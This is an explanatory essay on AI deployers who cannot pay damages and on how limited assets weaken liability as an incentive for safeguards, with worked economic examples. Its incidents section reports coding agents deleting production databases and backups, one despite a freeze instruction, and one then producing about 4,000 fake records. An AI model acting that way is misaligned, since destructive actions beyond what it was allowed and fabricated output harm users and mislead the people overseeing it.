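# Judgment-proof AI deployers and the limits of liability as a safety incentive

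## How liability is meant to make AI deployers careful

A person or business is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court might award against it. The term comes from debt collection, and economists use it to describe a problem of incentives. Many countries rely on lawsuits to make people careful, on the theory that anyone who expects to pay for an accident will spend something to prevent it. That incentive is weaker when the person responsible has few assets to lose. The problem long predates AI, and it now concerns AI deployers, the businesses and people who put AI agents to work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, treats the judgment-proof problem as the standard example of a distortion that compulsory insurance can help correct.

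### AI agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending payments or changing files, with little human approval. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, a product had to be able to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside itself through software tools, and adapt to new tasks. The third ability matters most for accident law. A chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running faulty code, whereas an agent with access to a server can run the code itself.

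In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish setting a goal, which the human user still does, from choosing the means, which the agent does. A business that gives an agent a goal therefore does not know in advance every step the agent will take.

Suppose a small bookkeeping company uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. A model provider trained the underlying model. A software company built a bill-paying product around it, with connections to banks and email. The bookkeeping company subscribes to the product, opens its clients' accounts to it and sets it to work, which makes the bookkeeping company the deployer. The clients are its customers. Beyond them are people who never agreed to any of this, such as a supplier whose order records the agent deletes while retrieving a missing invoice. (The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" in the same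 sense. Reed and colleagues call this business the user, and keep "deployer" for the software company in the middle.)

Each of these parties controls a different part of the risk. The model provider can test the model and train it to behave well. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU law, says that when an agent might reproduce sensitive training data, fixing the model is more reliable than adding separate safeguards to every product built on it. The provider's choices also affect many agents, since nearly all of those that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The software company chooses which tools the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The bookkeeping company decides what to use the agent for, which accounts it can access, how much it may spend and whether anyone watches it. Its clients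 can check their statements. The supplier can do little beyond keeping backups.

Knowledge is just as scattered. Reed and colleagues observe that model providers know their models' failings but not what customers will do with them, while product builders are often smaller and less technically able. The business at the end of the chain understands its own work best, but may never hear of a failing that someone further up has found, partly because of commercial secrecy. Some risks also appear only when components from different companies run together, so nobody could have warned of them beforehand. A deployer with every reason to be careful can therefore remove only some of the risk.

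### Strict liability and negligence

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money, called damages. Economists call the party that caused the harm the injurer. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

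In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for how much care the law requires. Under this test, which Shavell (2002) recounts in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Few courts do this calculation explicitly, but Shavell thinks they weigh the risk against the burden of the precaution in roughly this way.

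When the bookkeeping company's agent deletes the supplier's records, strict liability makes the company pay whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a court must also decide what the company did and what it should have done. For example, the company may have let the agent edit records when it only needed to read them. Such judgments are hard when the technology is new. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable, and it is difficult to fault anyone for failing to prevent what they could not foresee. Which rule should govern AI agents, and which company in the chain should be liable for them, remains in dispute.

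### The argument for deterrence

The economic case for liability is that it makes injurers count other people's losses as their own. Shavell illustrates this with an accident that would cause a loss of 100, where the injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The total cost at each level is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost under strict liability | Injurer's cost under negligence |
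|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

For the bookkeeping company, moderate care might mean a trial run on dummy accounts and a cap on payments. High care might add an employee who approves every transaction. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected harm, so it is worth doing, but moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though accidents still happen one time in ten.

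With no liability, the company would take no care, because care costs it money and the benefit goes to others. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, so the cheapest option for the company is also the cheapest for society. A negligence rule leads to the same choice. If courts set the required standard at moderate care, the company can spend 3 and owe nothing, whereas carelessness would cost it 15 on average.

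Strict liability and negligence have different effects on the activity level, meaning whether and how much someone engages in a risky activity, as distinct from how carefully. In Shavell's continuation of the example, the injurer gains 40 from engaging in the activity once, another 20 from a second time and another 9 from a third. Each time costs society 13, made up of 3 for care and 10 in expected harm, so engaging twice is best for society. A strictly liable injurer bears the full 13 each time and stops at two. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays only the 3 for care, so it engages a third time, even though its gain of 9 is less than the cost to society. Courts seldom correct for this because they would have to judge how much the activity is worth to the injurer. For an AI deployer, the activity level is whether it uses agents and how many tasks it gives them.

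Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For AI agents, an example might be whether anyone actually reads the logs. A court applying a negligence rule will struggle to find out, so a deployer that knows this can read them less. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the accident however careful it was, so it has a reason to read the logs whenever doing so costs less than the accident losses it expects to prevent.

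*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, argues that holding the human behind an agent accountable does not deter harm that nobody could practicably have prevented. Liability would indeed not make the human more careful in such cases, but strict liability would still give them a reason to use the agent less, or to keep it away from tasks where its unpreventable errors do more damage than the work is worth.

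Deterrence and compensation are separate goals, although one payment often serves both. If the supplier has insurance against lost data, it may recover its full loss while the bookkeeping company pays nothing and is not deterred. A fine equal to the harm would deter the company as well as damages would, but leave the supplier with its loss. Shavell warns against confusing the two goals when an injurer cannot pay. A public fund for the victims of penniless deployers would compensate the victims but leave the deployers as careless as before.

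The argument is largely theoretical. In 2002 Shavell described the empirical work on whether liability reduces accidents as somewhat limited, and most of the studies he listed concerned cars. The argument also assumes that injurers calculate the consequences of their actions, that victims sue and that courts measure harm correctly. These assumptions can fail for AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), for example, points out that people turn to AI tools for legal help because they lack the expertise and money that a lawsuit requires.

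### Customers and strangers

Customers, as well as liability, can keep a business careful, because they can refuse to buy. Shavell gives the example of a product that costs 10 to make. Without care, it also causes the buyer expected losses of 9. Care costs the firm 2 and cuts those losses to 3. A buyer who understands the risk sees a full cost of 19 from a careless firm and 15 from a careful one, so the careless firm loses its customers even if no court ever makes it pay.

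The result depends on what customers know. When they cannot tell a safe firm from a dangerous one, no firm gains by spending on safety, and liability is again needed as an incentive. Business customers tend to be better informed because they buy repeatedly and in quantity. The bookkeeping company's clients are somewhere in between. They can ask for a contractual guarantee against wrong payments and switch companies after a bad month, but they probably cannot judge how well the company has set up its agent.

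The supplier buys nothing from the deployer and has no contract with it, so it can't get a lower price to reflect the danger, rely on contract terms or take its business elsewhere. Apart from regulation, the threat of a lawsuit is the deployer's main reason to care about the supplier's losses, and if that threat is weak, little else replaces it.

Records of past incidents suggest that third parties bear a good part of the harm from AI, though the share depends on what is counted. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, but 198 involved malicious use, such as fraud with faked video, which is a different problem from carelessness. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that sensational cases probably attract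 more reports, and that an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found that the person using the system was usually the one harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which used the AI Incident Database, found harm to the public in 39% of cases and to users in 35%, with some cases in both groups. None of these studies counts AI agents separately.

There is also some evidence that companies attend to harm when someone can make them pay for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms spread across society, such as disinformation, where no single victim has much of a claim. Companies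 had warned of the relevant risk before 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied, but before only 24% of incidents involving systems they had only deployed. The study measured what companies disclosed, not what they spent on care, so it supports the deterrence argument only indirectly. It also excludes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents collected, because they involved no company that files with the commission. The companies that don't file include OpenAI and Anthropic as well as small businesses, so the number of excluded incidents doesn't show how many deployers are short of money.

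### When the company runs out of money

Most sizeable businesses are companies with limited liability, which means that the company owes its own debts and its shareholders can ordinarily lose only what they put in. This lets people invest without risking their homes, but it also caps what an accident can cost them. *How to Count AIs* points out that limited liability is different from no liability. The company must still pay with everything it has, and in some circumstances courts can hold the owners liable too. An individual who runs a business without forming a company has no such protection, but may have few assets to take.

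If the damages exceed what the company owns, it usually goes bankrupt, and its creditors, including the victim, are paid in order. In the United States, lenders who hold collateral are paid first, up to its value. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, along with certain favored debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes. Accident victims are generally ordinary unsecured creditors, who divide whatever remains in proportion to their claims before shareholders receive anything.

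Suppose the bookkeeping company has assets of $500,000, all pledged to a bank that lent it $300,000, and owes $50,000 in unpaid bills. Its agent then destroys records worth $1.95 million to the supplier, and the company has no insurance. The bank recovers its loan in full. That leaves $200,000, before costs, wages and taxes, for the remaining $2 million in claims, or ten cents on the dollar, so the supplier gets $195,000. Unlike the bank, which could examine the business, set an interest rate and demand security before lending, the supplier learned of its exposure only when the records vanished.

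The shareholders lose the $150,000 that the company was worth after its debts. They would have lost the same amount if the records had been worth twice or ten times as much. Deployers in this position are not hard to find. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that AI legal help often comes from early-stage companies with limited funds. Yet the standard argument depends on the injurer paying for all the harm it causes, and it is unclear how much of it holds when the deployer cannot pay.

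## Why limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

If damages exceeded what the bookkeeping company could pay, its owners would lose the same $150,000 no matter how large the excess. Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) were among the first formal analyses of how this changes behavior before an accident. Most later work starts from Shavell's version, which also covers whether to engage in a risky activity and whether to buy insurance.

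### Shavell's model

Let x be the injurer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm if an accident happens, and y the injurer's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants to keep the sum of care and expected harm as low as possible:

x + p(x)·h

An injurer under strict liability minimizes something slightly different, because it can never pay more than it has:

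x + p(x)·min(y, h)

The term min(y, h) is the smaller of y and h. If the injurer's assets cover the harm, the two sums are identical and liability works as intended. If they don't, the injurer ignores the shortfall, h − y, which the victims bear. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

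An injurer whose assets y are less than the harm h therefore takes too little care. Another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it lowers expected costs by more than a dollar. For society, the saving is the fall in the probability of harm multiplied by h. For the injurer, it is the same fall multiplied by only y, so the injurer stops spending sooner. Society's best level of care satisfies −p′(x)·h = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes with care, while the injurer stops where −p′(x)·y = 1. Care falls as assets fall, and an injurer with very few assets takes none.

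The same shortfall leads to too much risky activity. If the activity is worth b to the injurer, society gains from it only when b exceeds x + p(x)·h, but the injurer goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)·y. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million.

### A worked example

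Suppose a small firm with $200,000 in assets and no insurance uses an AI agent to maintain its clients' servers. In a bad accident, the agent would expose or delete data belonging to the clients' own customers and cause $5 million in harm. The firm can run the agent for a year with no safeguards, with basic ones such as restricted permissions, or with full ones, which add a test environment and an employee who approves risky changes. Under the negligence rule in the last column, courts require full safeguards.

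| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Basic | $1,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $51,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Full | $20,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,400 | $20,000 |

Full safeguards are best for society, but the firm chooses basic ones. Moving from basic to full safeguards would cost the firm another $19,000 and reduce expected harm by $40,000, but it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $1,600. Nearly all of the benefit would go to people the firm could not afford to compensate.

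Liability still gives the firm some incentive to take care. It buys basic safeguards because they cost $1,000 and reduce its expected loss by $2,000. A deployer with less than $100,000 in assets would not buy them, because halving a 2% chance of losing everything would be worth less than $1,000 to it. Full safeguards cost a further $19,000 and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.2%, so under strict liability they are worthwhile only for a deployer with more than $2.375 million.

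That threshold is less than half of the possible harm, so a deployer can be unable to pay in full and still take the right amount of care. This is partly because the example has only three levels of safeguards. In Shavell's model, care can vary by any amount, and under strict liability any shortfall in assets reduces it at least a little. In practice, safeguards often come in large steps, so a firm's assets can vary widely without changing how much care it takes. In the example, doubling the firm's assets to $400,000 would not change its choice.

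### Agents that cost more than they earn

Suppose the agent earns the firm $40,000 a year before safeguards and accidents. With full safeguards, it would cost society $30,000, so it would be worth running. The firm instead runs it with basic safeguards, which costs society $51,000. The firm expects to keep $37,000 after its own costs, while society as a whole has a net loss of $11,000.

An agent that earned only $25,000 would not be worth running with any of these safeguards. Under strict liability, a deployer able to pay $5 million would leave it switched off, but the firm would still expect to make $22,000 from it. The firm would expect to profit from any agent that earns more than $3,000. The firm can also undercut a solvent competitor, whose safeguards and expected liability cost $30,000 for the same work.

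The problem grows with the number of agents. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, note that firms able to escape liability through bankruptcy are unlikely to choose the right level of care or the right scale of operation. Suppose the firm runs 50 agents with basic safeguards, each with an independent 1% chance of an accident. Expected harm is $2.5 million a year, but the firm can lose its $200,000 only once. The chance of at least one accident is about 40%, so the firm's expected loss is about $79,000. If a single flaw in the underlying model would make all 50 agents fail together, the chance of losing everything falls to 1% and the firm's expected loss to $2,000, the same as for one agent, while expected harm is still $2.5 million. Such failures are a realistic concern because most AI agents run on a few families of models.

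### Negligence and strict liability

Shavell found that negligence keeps injurers careful at lower levels of assets than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a deployer that spends $20,000 on full safeguards still faces a 0.2% chance of losing its assets. Under negligence, it owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so full safeguards cost it only the $20,000. Basic safeguards have an expected cost of $1,000 plus 1% of its assets. Full safeguards are therefore cheaper for the deployer under negligence once its assets exceed $1.9 million, compared with $2.375 million under strict liability.

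Deployers with assets between those two figures take full care only under negligence. The firm with $200,000 is far below that range and chooses basic safeguards under either rule. But negligence still allows too much activity. A deployer with $3 million would run an agent that earned $25,000, even though the agent would cost society $30,000.

Even this advantage depends on how courts treat causation. A careless defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest wrote in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003) that negligence would remain superior under this test. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reached a different conclusion in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005) for care that makes accidents less likely. In the example, full safeguards would leave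 a 0.2% risk, so a deployer with basic safeguards would be liable for only the other 0.8 percentage points of its 1% risk. Its expected cost becomes $1,000 plus 0.8% of its assets, which equals the $20,000 cost of full safeguards when its assets are $2.375 million, the same threshold as under strict liability. The advantage disappears because a careless deployer, like a careful one, no longer pays for accidents that full safeguards would not have prevented. In practice, the size of this effect depends on who bears the burden of proof, since it may be impossible to establish whether an employee would have stopped a particular deletion.

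Mistakes by courts can make negligence a weaker incentive to take care than strict liability. Suppose courts always recognize full safeguards but wrongly excuse half of the deployers that used less. The expected liability of a deployer with basic safeguards falls to 0.5% of its assets, and full safeguards become worthwhile only for deployers with more than $3.8 million in assets. Such errors are plausible when the evidence consists of access settings and logs that only the deployer fully understands.

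Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, propose requiring less care from defendants with few assets. Suppose the example also included intermediate safeguards that cost $2,500 and reduce the risk to 0.7%. The firm with $200,000 would not choose them under strict liability, where they would cost it $3,900 in total, or under a negligence rule that requires full safeguards. But if courts required only the intermediate safeguards, the firm could avoid liability by spending $2,500, which is less than the $3,000 it bears with basic safeguards. It would comply, and the total cost to society would fall from $51,000 to $37,500.

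A lower standard for everyone would also let wealthy deployers take less care. A standard that varied with each defendant's assets would avoid this problem, but it would reward companies for holding few assets. Ganuza and Gomez acknowledge that their rule does not work when injurers can manipulate their assets, and suggest that it suits everyday activities such as cycling and gardening. Companies can move assets more easily than cyclists can, so the rule is a poor fit for many AI deployers.

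### When care uses up the assets

Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the money available for damages. This is reasonable when care consists of attention, such as reading an agent's logs, but not when a company buys monitoring software with money that victims could later claim. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that in the second case an injurer facing bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little.

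Limited assets can either lower or raise an injurer's spending on safeguards. They lower it because the injurer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. They raise it because money spent on safeguards is no longer available to compensate victims, so victims in effect subsidize the care. As Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, if an accident would bankrupt the injurer anyway, each dollar of care costs it only 1 − p dollars on average, where p is the probability of an accident.

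The subsidy can be the larger effect for a different agent, one that causes frequent but smaller accidents. Suppose each accident does $100,000 of harm. Moderate safeguards cost $10,000 and leave a 30% chance of an accident, while heavy ones cost $25,000 and leave a 16% chance. Moderate safeguards are slightly better for society, with a total expected cost of $40,000 compared with $41,000. A deployer with $110,000 that buys moderate safeguards has $100,000 left, exactly enough to pay for an accident, so its expected cost is also $40,000. If it buys heavy safeguards, it has only $85,000 left to lose, and its expected cost falls to $38,600. It therefore takes more care than is best for society, as would any deployer with assets between $100,000 and $118,750 choosing between these two options.

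This exception probably matters little for rare disasters. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, show that injurers can take some excess care even when an accident is very unlikely. But the discount on each dollar of care equals the probability of an accident, so at 1% it is one cent. In the $5 million accident example, paying for safeguards out of the same assets lowers the strict-liability threshold for full safeguards only from $2.375 million to about $2.371 million. Beard's result also requires that money not spent on care stay in the company. Owners who can lawfully pay it to themselves as dividends can put it out of the victims' reach without buying safeguards.

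Legal costs can make the original problem worse. Miceli and Segerson assume that the injurer's own lawyers are paid before the victim, so suing is worthwhile only if the injurer's remaining assets exceed both sides' combined legal costs. If a lawsuit costs each side $50,000, victims would not sue a deployer with $100,000 or less, however strong their case, and the deployer would spend nothing on care.

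### Safeguards that limit the damage

Some safeguards limit the harm an accident causes rather than its likelihood. For an AI agent, examples include backups, spending limits, and automatic shutdown. Limited assets weaken the incentive to use these safeguards even more than the incentive to prevent accidents, because a bankrupt deployer loses all its assets whether the harm slightly exceeds them or is a hundred times as large.

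Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and a $5,000 backup system would reduce the harm from $5 million to $1 million. The system lowers the expected cost to society from $50,000 to $15,000. But it raises the expected cost to a deployer with $200,000 in assets from $2,000 to $7,000, because an accident would take all of the deployer's assets with or without the backups.

A deployer with $1.2 million would also refuse to buy backups, even though with them it could pay for the accident in full. Its total expected cost would be $15,000 with backups. Without them, an accident would bankrupt it, but its expected cost would be only $12,000. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that under strict liability such an injurer takes either the best level of care for society or none. It switches to proper care when its assets reach the harm that would remain with that care, plus the cost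 of the care divided by the probability of an accident. Here that is $1 million plus $500,000, or $1.5 million.

Negligence works much better than strict liability for safeguards of this kind. A deployer required to keep backups can spend $5,000 on them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than a 1% chance of losing its assets if those exceed $500,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that negligence keeps this advantage even when a careless deployer is liable only for the harm its carelessness caused, because it would still owe the extra $4 million, more than enough to bankrupt it. Requiring backups would therefore lead many deployers, although not the smallest, to keep them when strict liability would not.

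When a deployer can both prevent accidents and limit the harm they cause, it may spend too much on prevention and too little on limiting harm. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest compare radar, which prevents collisions at sea, with lifeboats, which save people afterward. A shipowner that leaves out lifeboats has more to lose from each collision, up to everything it owns, and so may overspend on radar. Similarly, a deployer might test its agent exhaustively but keep no backups, and it would look careful to anyone who examined only its testing. Many real safeguards do both. Restricted permissions, for instance, can prevent an agent from making some mistakes and limit the damage from others.

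### Risk aversion and future profits

The calculations so far treat a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as a cost of $2,000, but someone who dislikes risk would pay more than that to avoid it. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe 2007) shows that some risk-averse people who could not pay in full for an accident may take more care than some who could. In its numerical example, where the harm is 10, people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more. An accident would take everything the poorer group has, whereas a loss of 10 hurts richer people less the more they would have left.

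This could describe a freelancer who runs agents in their own name and has savings to protect. It applies less well to companies, whose shareholders can spread their money over many investments, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan suggest that ignoring risk aversion may be justified for firms. Even under Friehe's result, someone with almost nothing to lose takes little care.

Owners have more to lose than a company's current assets if bankruptcy would also cost them its future profits. If the firm with $200,000 had a client list and reputation that would bring in future profits worth another $1 million today, its owners would act as if they had $1.2 million to lose. That is still below the $2.375 million at which full safeguards become worthwhile under strict liability, but a more valuable business could exceed that threshold.

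How much this helps depends on whether the owners would lose those profits. A factory is hard to replace after bankruptcy, but a firm whose main tools are subscriptions to AI products could reopen under a new name within weeks if its clients were willing to follow. A startup that hopes for large profits may also have so little cash that it will fail within the year unless it grows quickly, so its owners may see little value in safeguards that slow it down.

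### Why higher damages don't help

Raising the penalty gives no further incentive to take care to a firm that already cannot pay it. American courts can raise penalties through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. But the firm with $200,000 loses $200,000 whether it owes $5 million or $50 million, so its choice of safeguards stays the same.

Higher damages can help when accidents vary in size and the injurer can afford to pay for some of them. Suppose half of an agent's accidents cause $50,000 of harm and half cause $350,000, for an average of $200,000. A deployer with $200,000 in assets pays in full for the small accidents but only $200,000 for the large ones, so it pays $125,000 on average. If courts charged it $200,000 for every accident, it would pay the average harm and have the right incentive to prevent accidents.

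Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that charging the same amount for every accident works only if the injurer's assets are at least as large as the average harm. With $150,000 in assets, the deployer would pay too little whatever the courts awarded. A flat charge also removes the reason to keep accidents small, so it is a bad policy where backups and spending limits matter. Some have separately proposed punitive damages for near misses by model providers, which would apply while the company still had money.

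Punitive damages are better suited to defendants who can pay but often escape being sued. Early writers treated inability to pay and escaping suit as one problem, and Summers's "disappearing defendant" covered both. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them. Inability to pay caps damages, while escaping detection reduces expected damages proportionally. If victims identify the responsible deployer in only 40% of cases, a deployer with $20 million expects to pay $2 million for each $5 million accident. That is below the $2.375 million threshold, so it chooses basic safeguards even though it could pay in full. Multiplying damages by 2.5 solves the problem, because the deployer then pays $12.5 million when identified, or $5 million per accident on average. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when the injurer has a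 significant chance of escaping liability.

If victims trace accidents to the firm with $200,000 in assets only 40% of the time, its expected loss from an accident falls to $80,000, and it drops even the basic safeguards. Applying the same multiplier, which raises the award from $5 million to $12.5 million, does not restore them, because the firm still pays only $200,000 when caught and nothing otherwise.

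The firm would behave differently if it had more at stake, or if it had to make a payment before any accident that depended on its safeguards. A liability insurance premium could be such a payment, but the firm has little reason to buy insurance. Suppose an insurer could verify full safeguards and charged only the expected cost of claims. Cover for $5 million would then cost $10,000 on top of the $20,000 for the safeguards. The firm would pay $30,000 to replace a burden of $3,000, and 96% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell found that an injurer who cannot pay for the harm, and who cares only about average costs, never buys such insurance voluntarily. This is one reason why *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers making insurance or a minimum level of assets a condition of engaging in the activity.

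## Which AI deployers cannot pay for the harm they might cause

A company can be judgment-proof for one use of an AI agent but not for another. A bakery that lets an agent write its menus could pay for almost any mistake the agent makes, but it probably couldn't if it used the agent to run payroll for other bakeries.

### Comparing assets with harm

A simple test of whether a deployer can pay is to divide its amount at stake by the plausible harm from one failure. The amount at stake is what victims could collect, which is the assets left after secured lenders take their share plus any insurance that would pay out. The plausible harm is the loss from a bad but realistic failure, including all losses from the same cause before someone stops it.

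A deployer with a ratio below 1 is judgment-proof for that failure, but it may still take proper care. In the earlier example of a $5 million accident, a deployer under strict liability would adopt full safeguards if its ratio was above a threshold of just under one half. The threshold would be lower if the safeguards were cheaper.

A deployer's ability to pay and the harm it might cause are both easy to misjudge. Insurers often cap AI claims well below the advertised policy limit. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites a figure from the insurance company Testudo that puts median damages in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million. People rarely sue over small losses,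 so this figure is a better guide to the harm from a serious failure than from a typical one.

The table applies the test to four kinds of deployer. The figures are illustrative, except for the bank's assets, which are roughly those of JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan had about $345 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of 2024.

| Deployer | Amount at stake | Failure | Harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
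| Individual running an open-weight agent | $50,000 | Agent corrupts another company's records | $4 million | 0.01 |
| Start-up selling an agent service | $1.5 million | Agent sends wrong payments for 500 customers | $10 million | 0.15 |
| Mid-sized firm | $20.5 million | Agent deletes one client's data | $4 million | 5.1 |
| The same mid-sized firm | $20.5 million | Agent deletes ten clients' data | $40 million | 0.51 |
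| Large bank | $345 billion | Agent causes errors across many accounts | $400 million | 860 |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so its developer usually can't see what an agent built on it is doing or switch it off. Victims may also struggle to find out who was running the agent. The median American family had a net worth of $192,900 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, but much of that wealth is in homes and retirement accounts, which the law often protects from creditors.

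The mid-sized firm is the hardest to classify. It could easily pay for one client's loss but not for ten, so whether it can cover the harm depends on whether its clients' agents share a setup that could fail for all of them at once. The bank could pay in either case. A bank might still count on a government rescue after a large enough disaster, a distortion that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls charity hazard, but very few agent failures would threaten a large bank's survival.

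### How little small firms have

Most small businesses would be near the top of the table. *Cash is King* (2016), by Farrell and Wheat of the JPMorgan Chase Institute, examined the bank accounts of 597,000 small American businesses. The median business held about $12,100 in cash on an average day, enough to cover 27 days of spending if its income stopped. The study is old, covers accounts at only one bank and doesn't distinguish businesses that use AI. It also leaves out equipment and buildings, although small firms have often pledged those to a lender.

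Many small firms also don't last long enough to pay a judgment. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new business establishments close within five years. A lawsuit over a complicated software failure can take several years, and the failure may go unnoticed for some time before anyone sues.

Start-ups with venture capital hold more cash, but investors give it to them to spend. A company with $3 million in the bank that loses $250,000 a month will run out in a year. If it is growing, its agents serve more customers each month while the money available to compensate them shrinks, so it can pay for a smaller share of the harm it might cause, even when the business is going to plan.

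### Why agents widen the gap

In older industries, a business usually had to own more to do more damage. A trucking company carrying a hundred times as much freight needed many more trucks, and accident victims could claim any value in those trucks that the company had not pledged to its lenders. AI agents weaken this link between what a business owns and the harm it can cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* observes that small AI legal companies can serve thousands of users cheaply, while their assets may not cover even a fraction of the harm from a systematic error.

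Agents also work inside other people's systems. A two-person firm might hold login credentials for a hospital's scheduling system or a manufacturer's order book. The possible loss then depends on how valuable those systems are to their owners and has little to do with the firm's size. Because agents act quickly, much of the damage may happen before anyone notices.

A single fault can also affect many customers. If a start-up gives its agent excessive permissions in a standard setup, every customer who uses that setup is exposed. A fault in one of the few widely used model families can affect many deployers at once. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

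Whether a deployer can pay for an accident depends on the accident's size, so deployers would not be better able to pay if accidents became less frequent. Accidents may be getting rarer for each use of AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents that grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025, while their index of usage grew by about 350%. The incident index is rough, since it mixes press reports and lawsuits with content moderation and account bans. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, as agents' abilities improve faster than their reliability.

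### What has happened so far

Much can depend on a small deployer such as PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud host. Salangsang reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the latest surviving copy was three months old.

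The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the company hadn't realized would allow this. Some of the details come from the agent's own account, which may be unreliable. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. None of these sources gives the loss in dollars, but Crane wrote that some customers could not operate their businesses without the software.

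If PocketOS had not recovered the data, its customers' losses could have exceeded what a small software company could pay. But the incident is weak evidence that limited liability made the company careless, because PocketOS already had a strong reason to prevent the deletion: it stood to lose its own data and possibly its business. It did not know how much access the token gave. The prospect of higher damages might have led it to check, but it still would not have known where to look.

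Other documented losses are small, or nobody has published their size. Trout and colleagues report that in 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then produced about 4,000 fake records. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800, which the airline could obviously afford, after its chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist.

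Insurers have seen a few larger claims. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, describes cases over vehicle safety systems and misleading statements to shareholders that could cost insurers around $100 million. Based on current claims, AI would still not rank among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss. None of these sources describes a deployer leaving a judgment unpaid, so the case that many deployers are judgment-proof rests on their finances and on what agents could do, rather than on a record of bankruptcies.

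### Why deployers rarely appear in lawsuits

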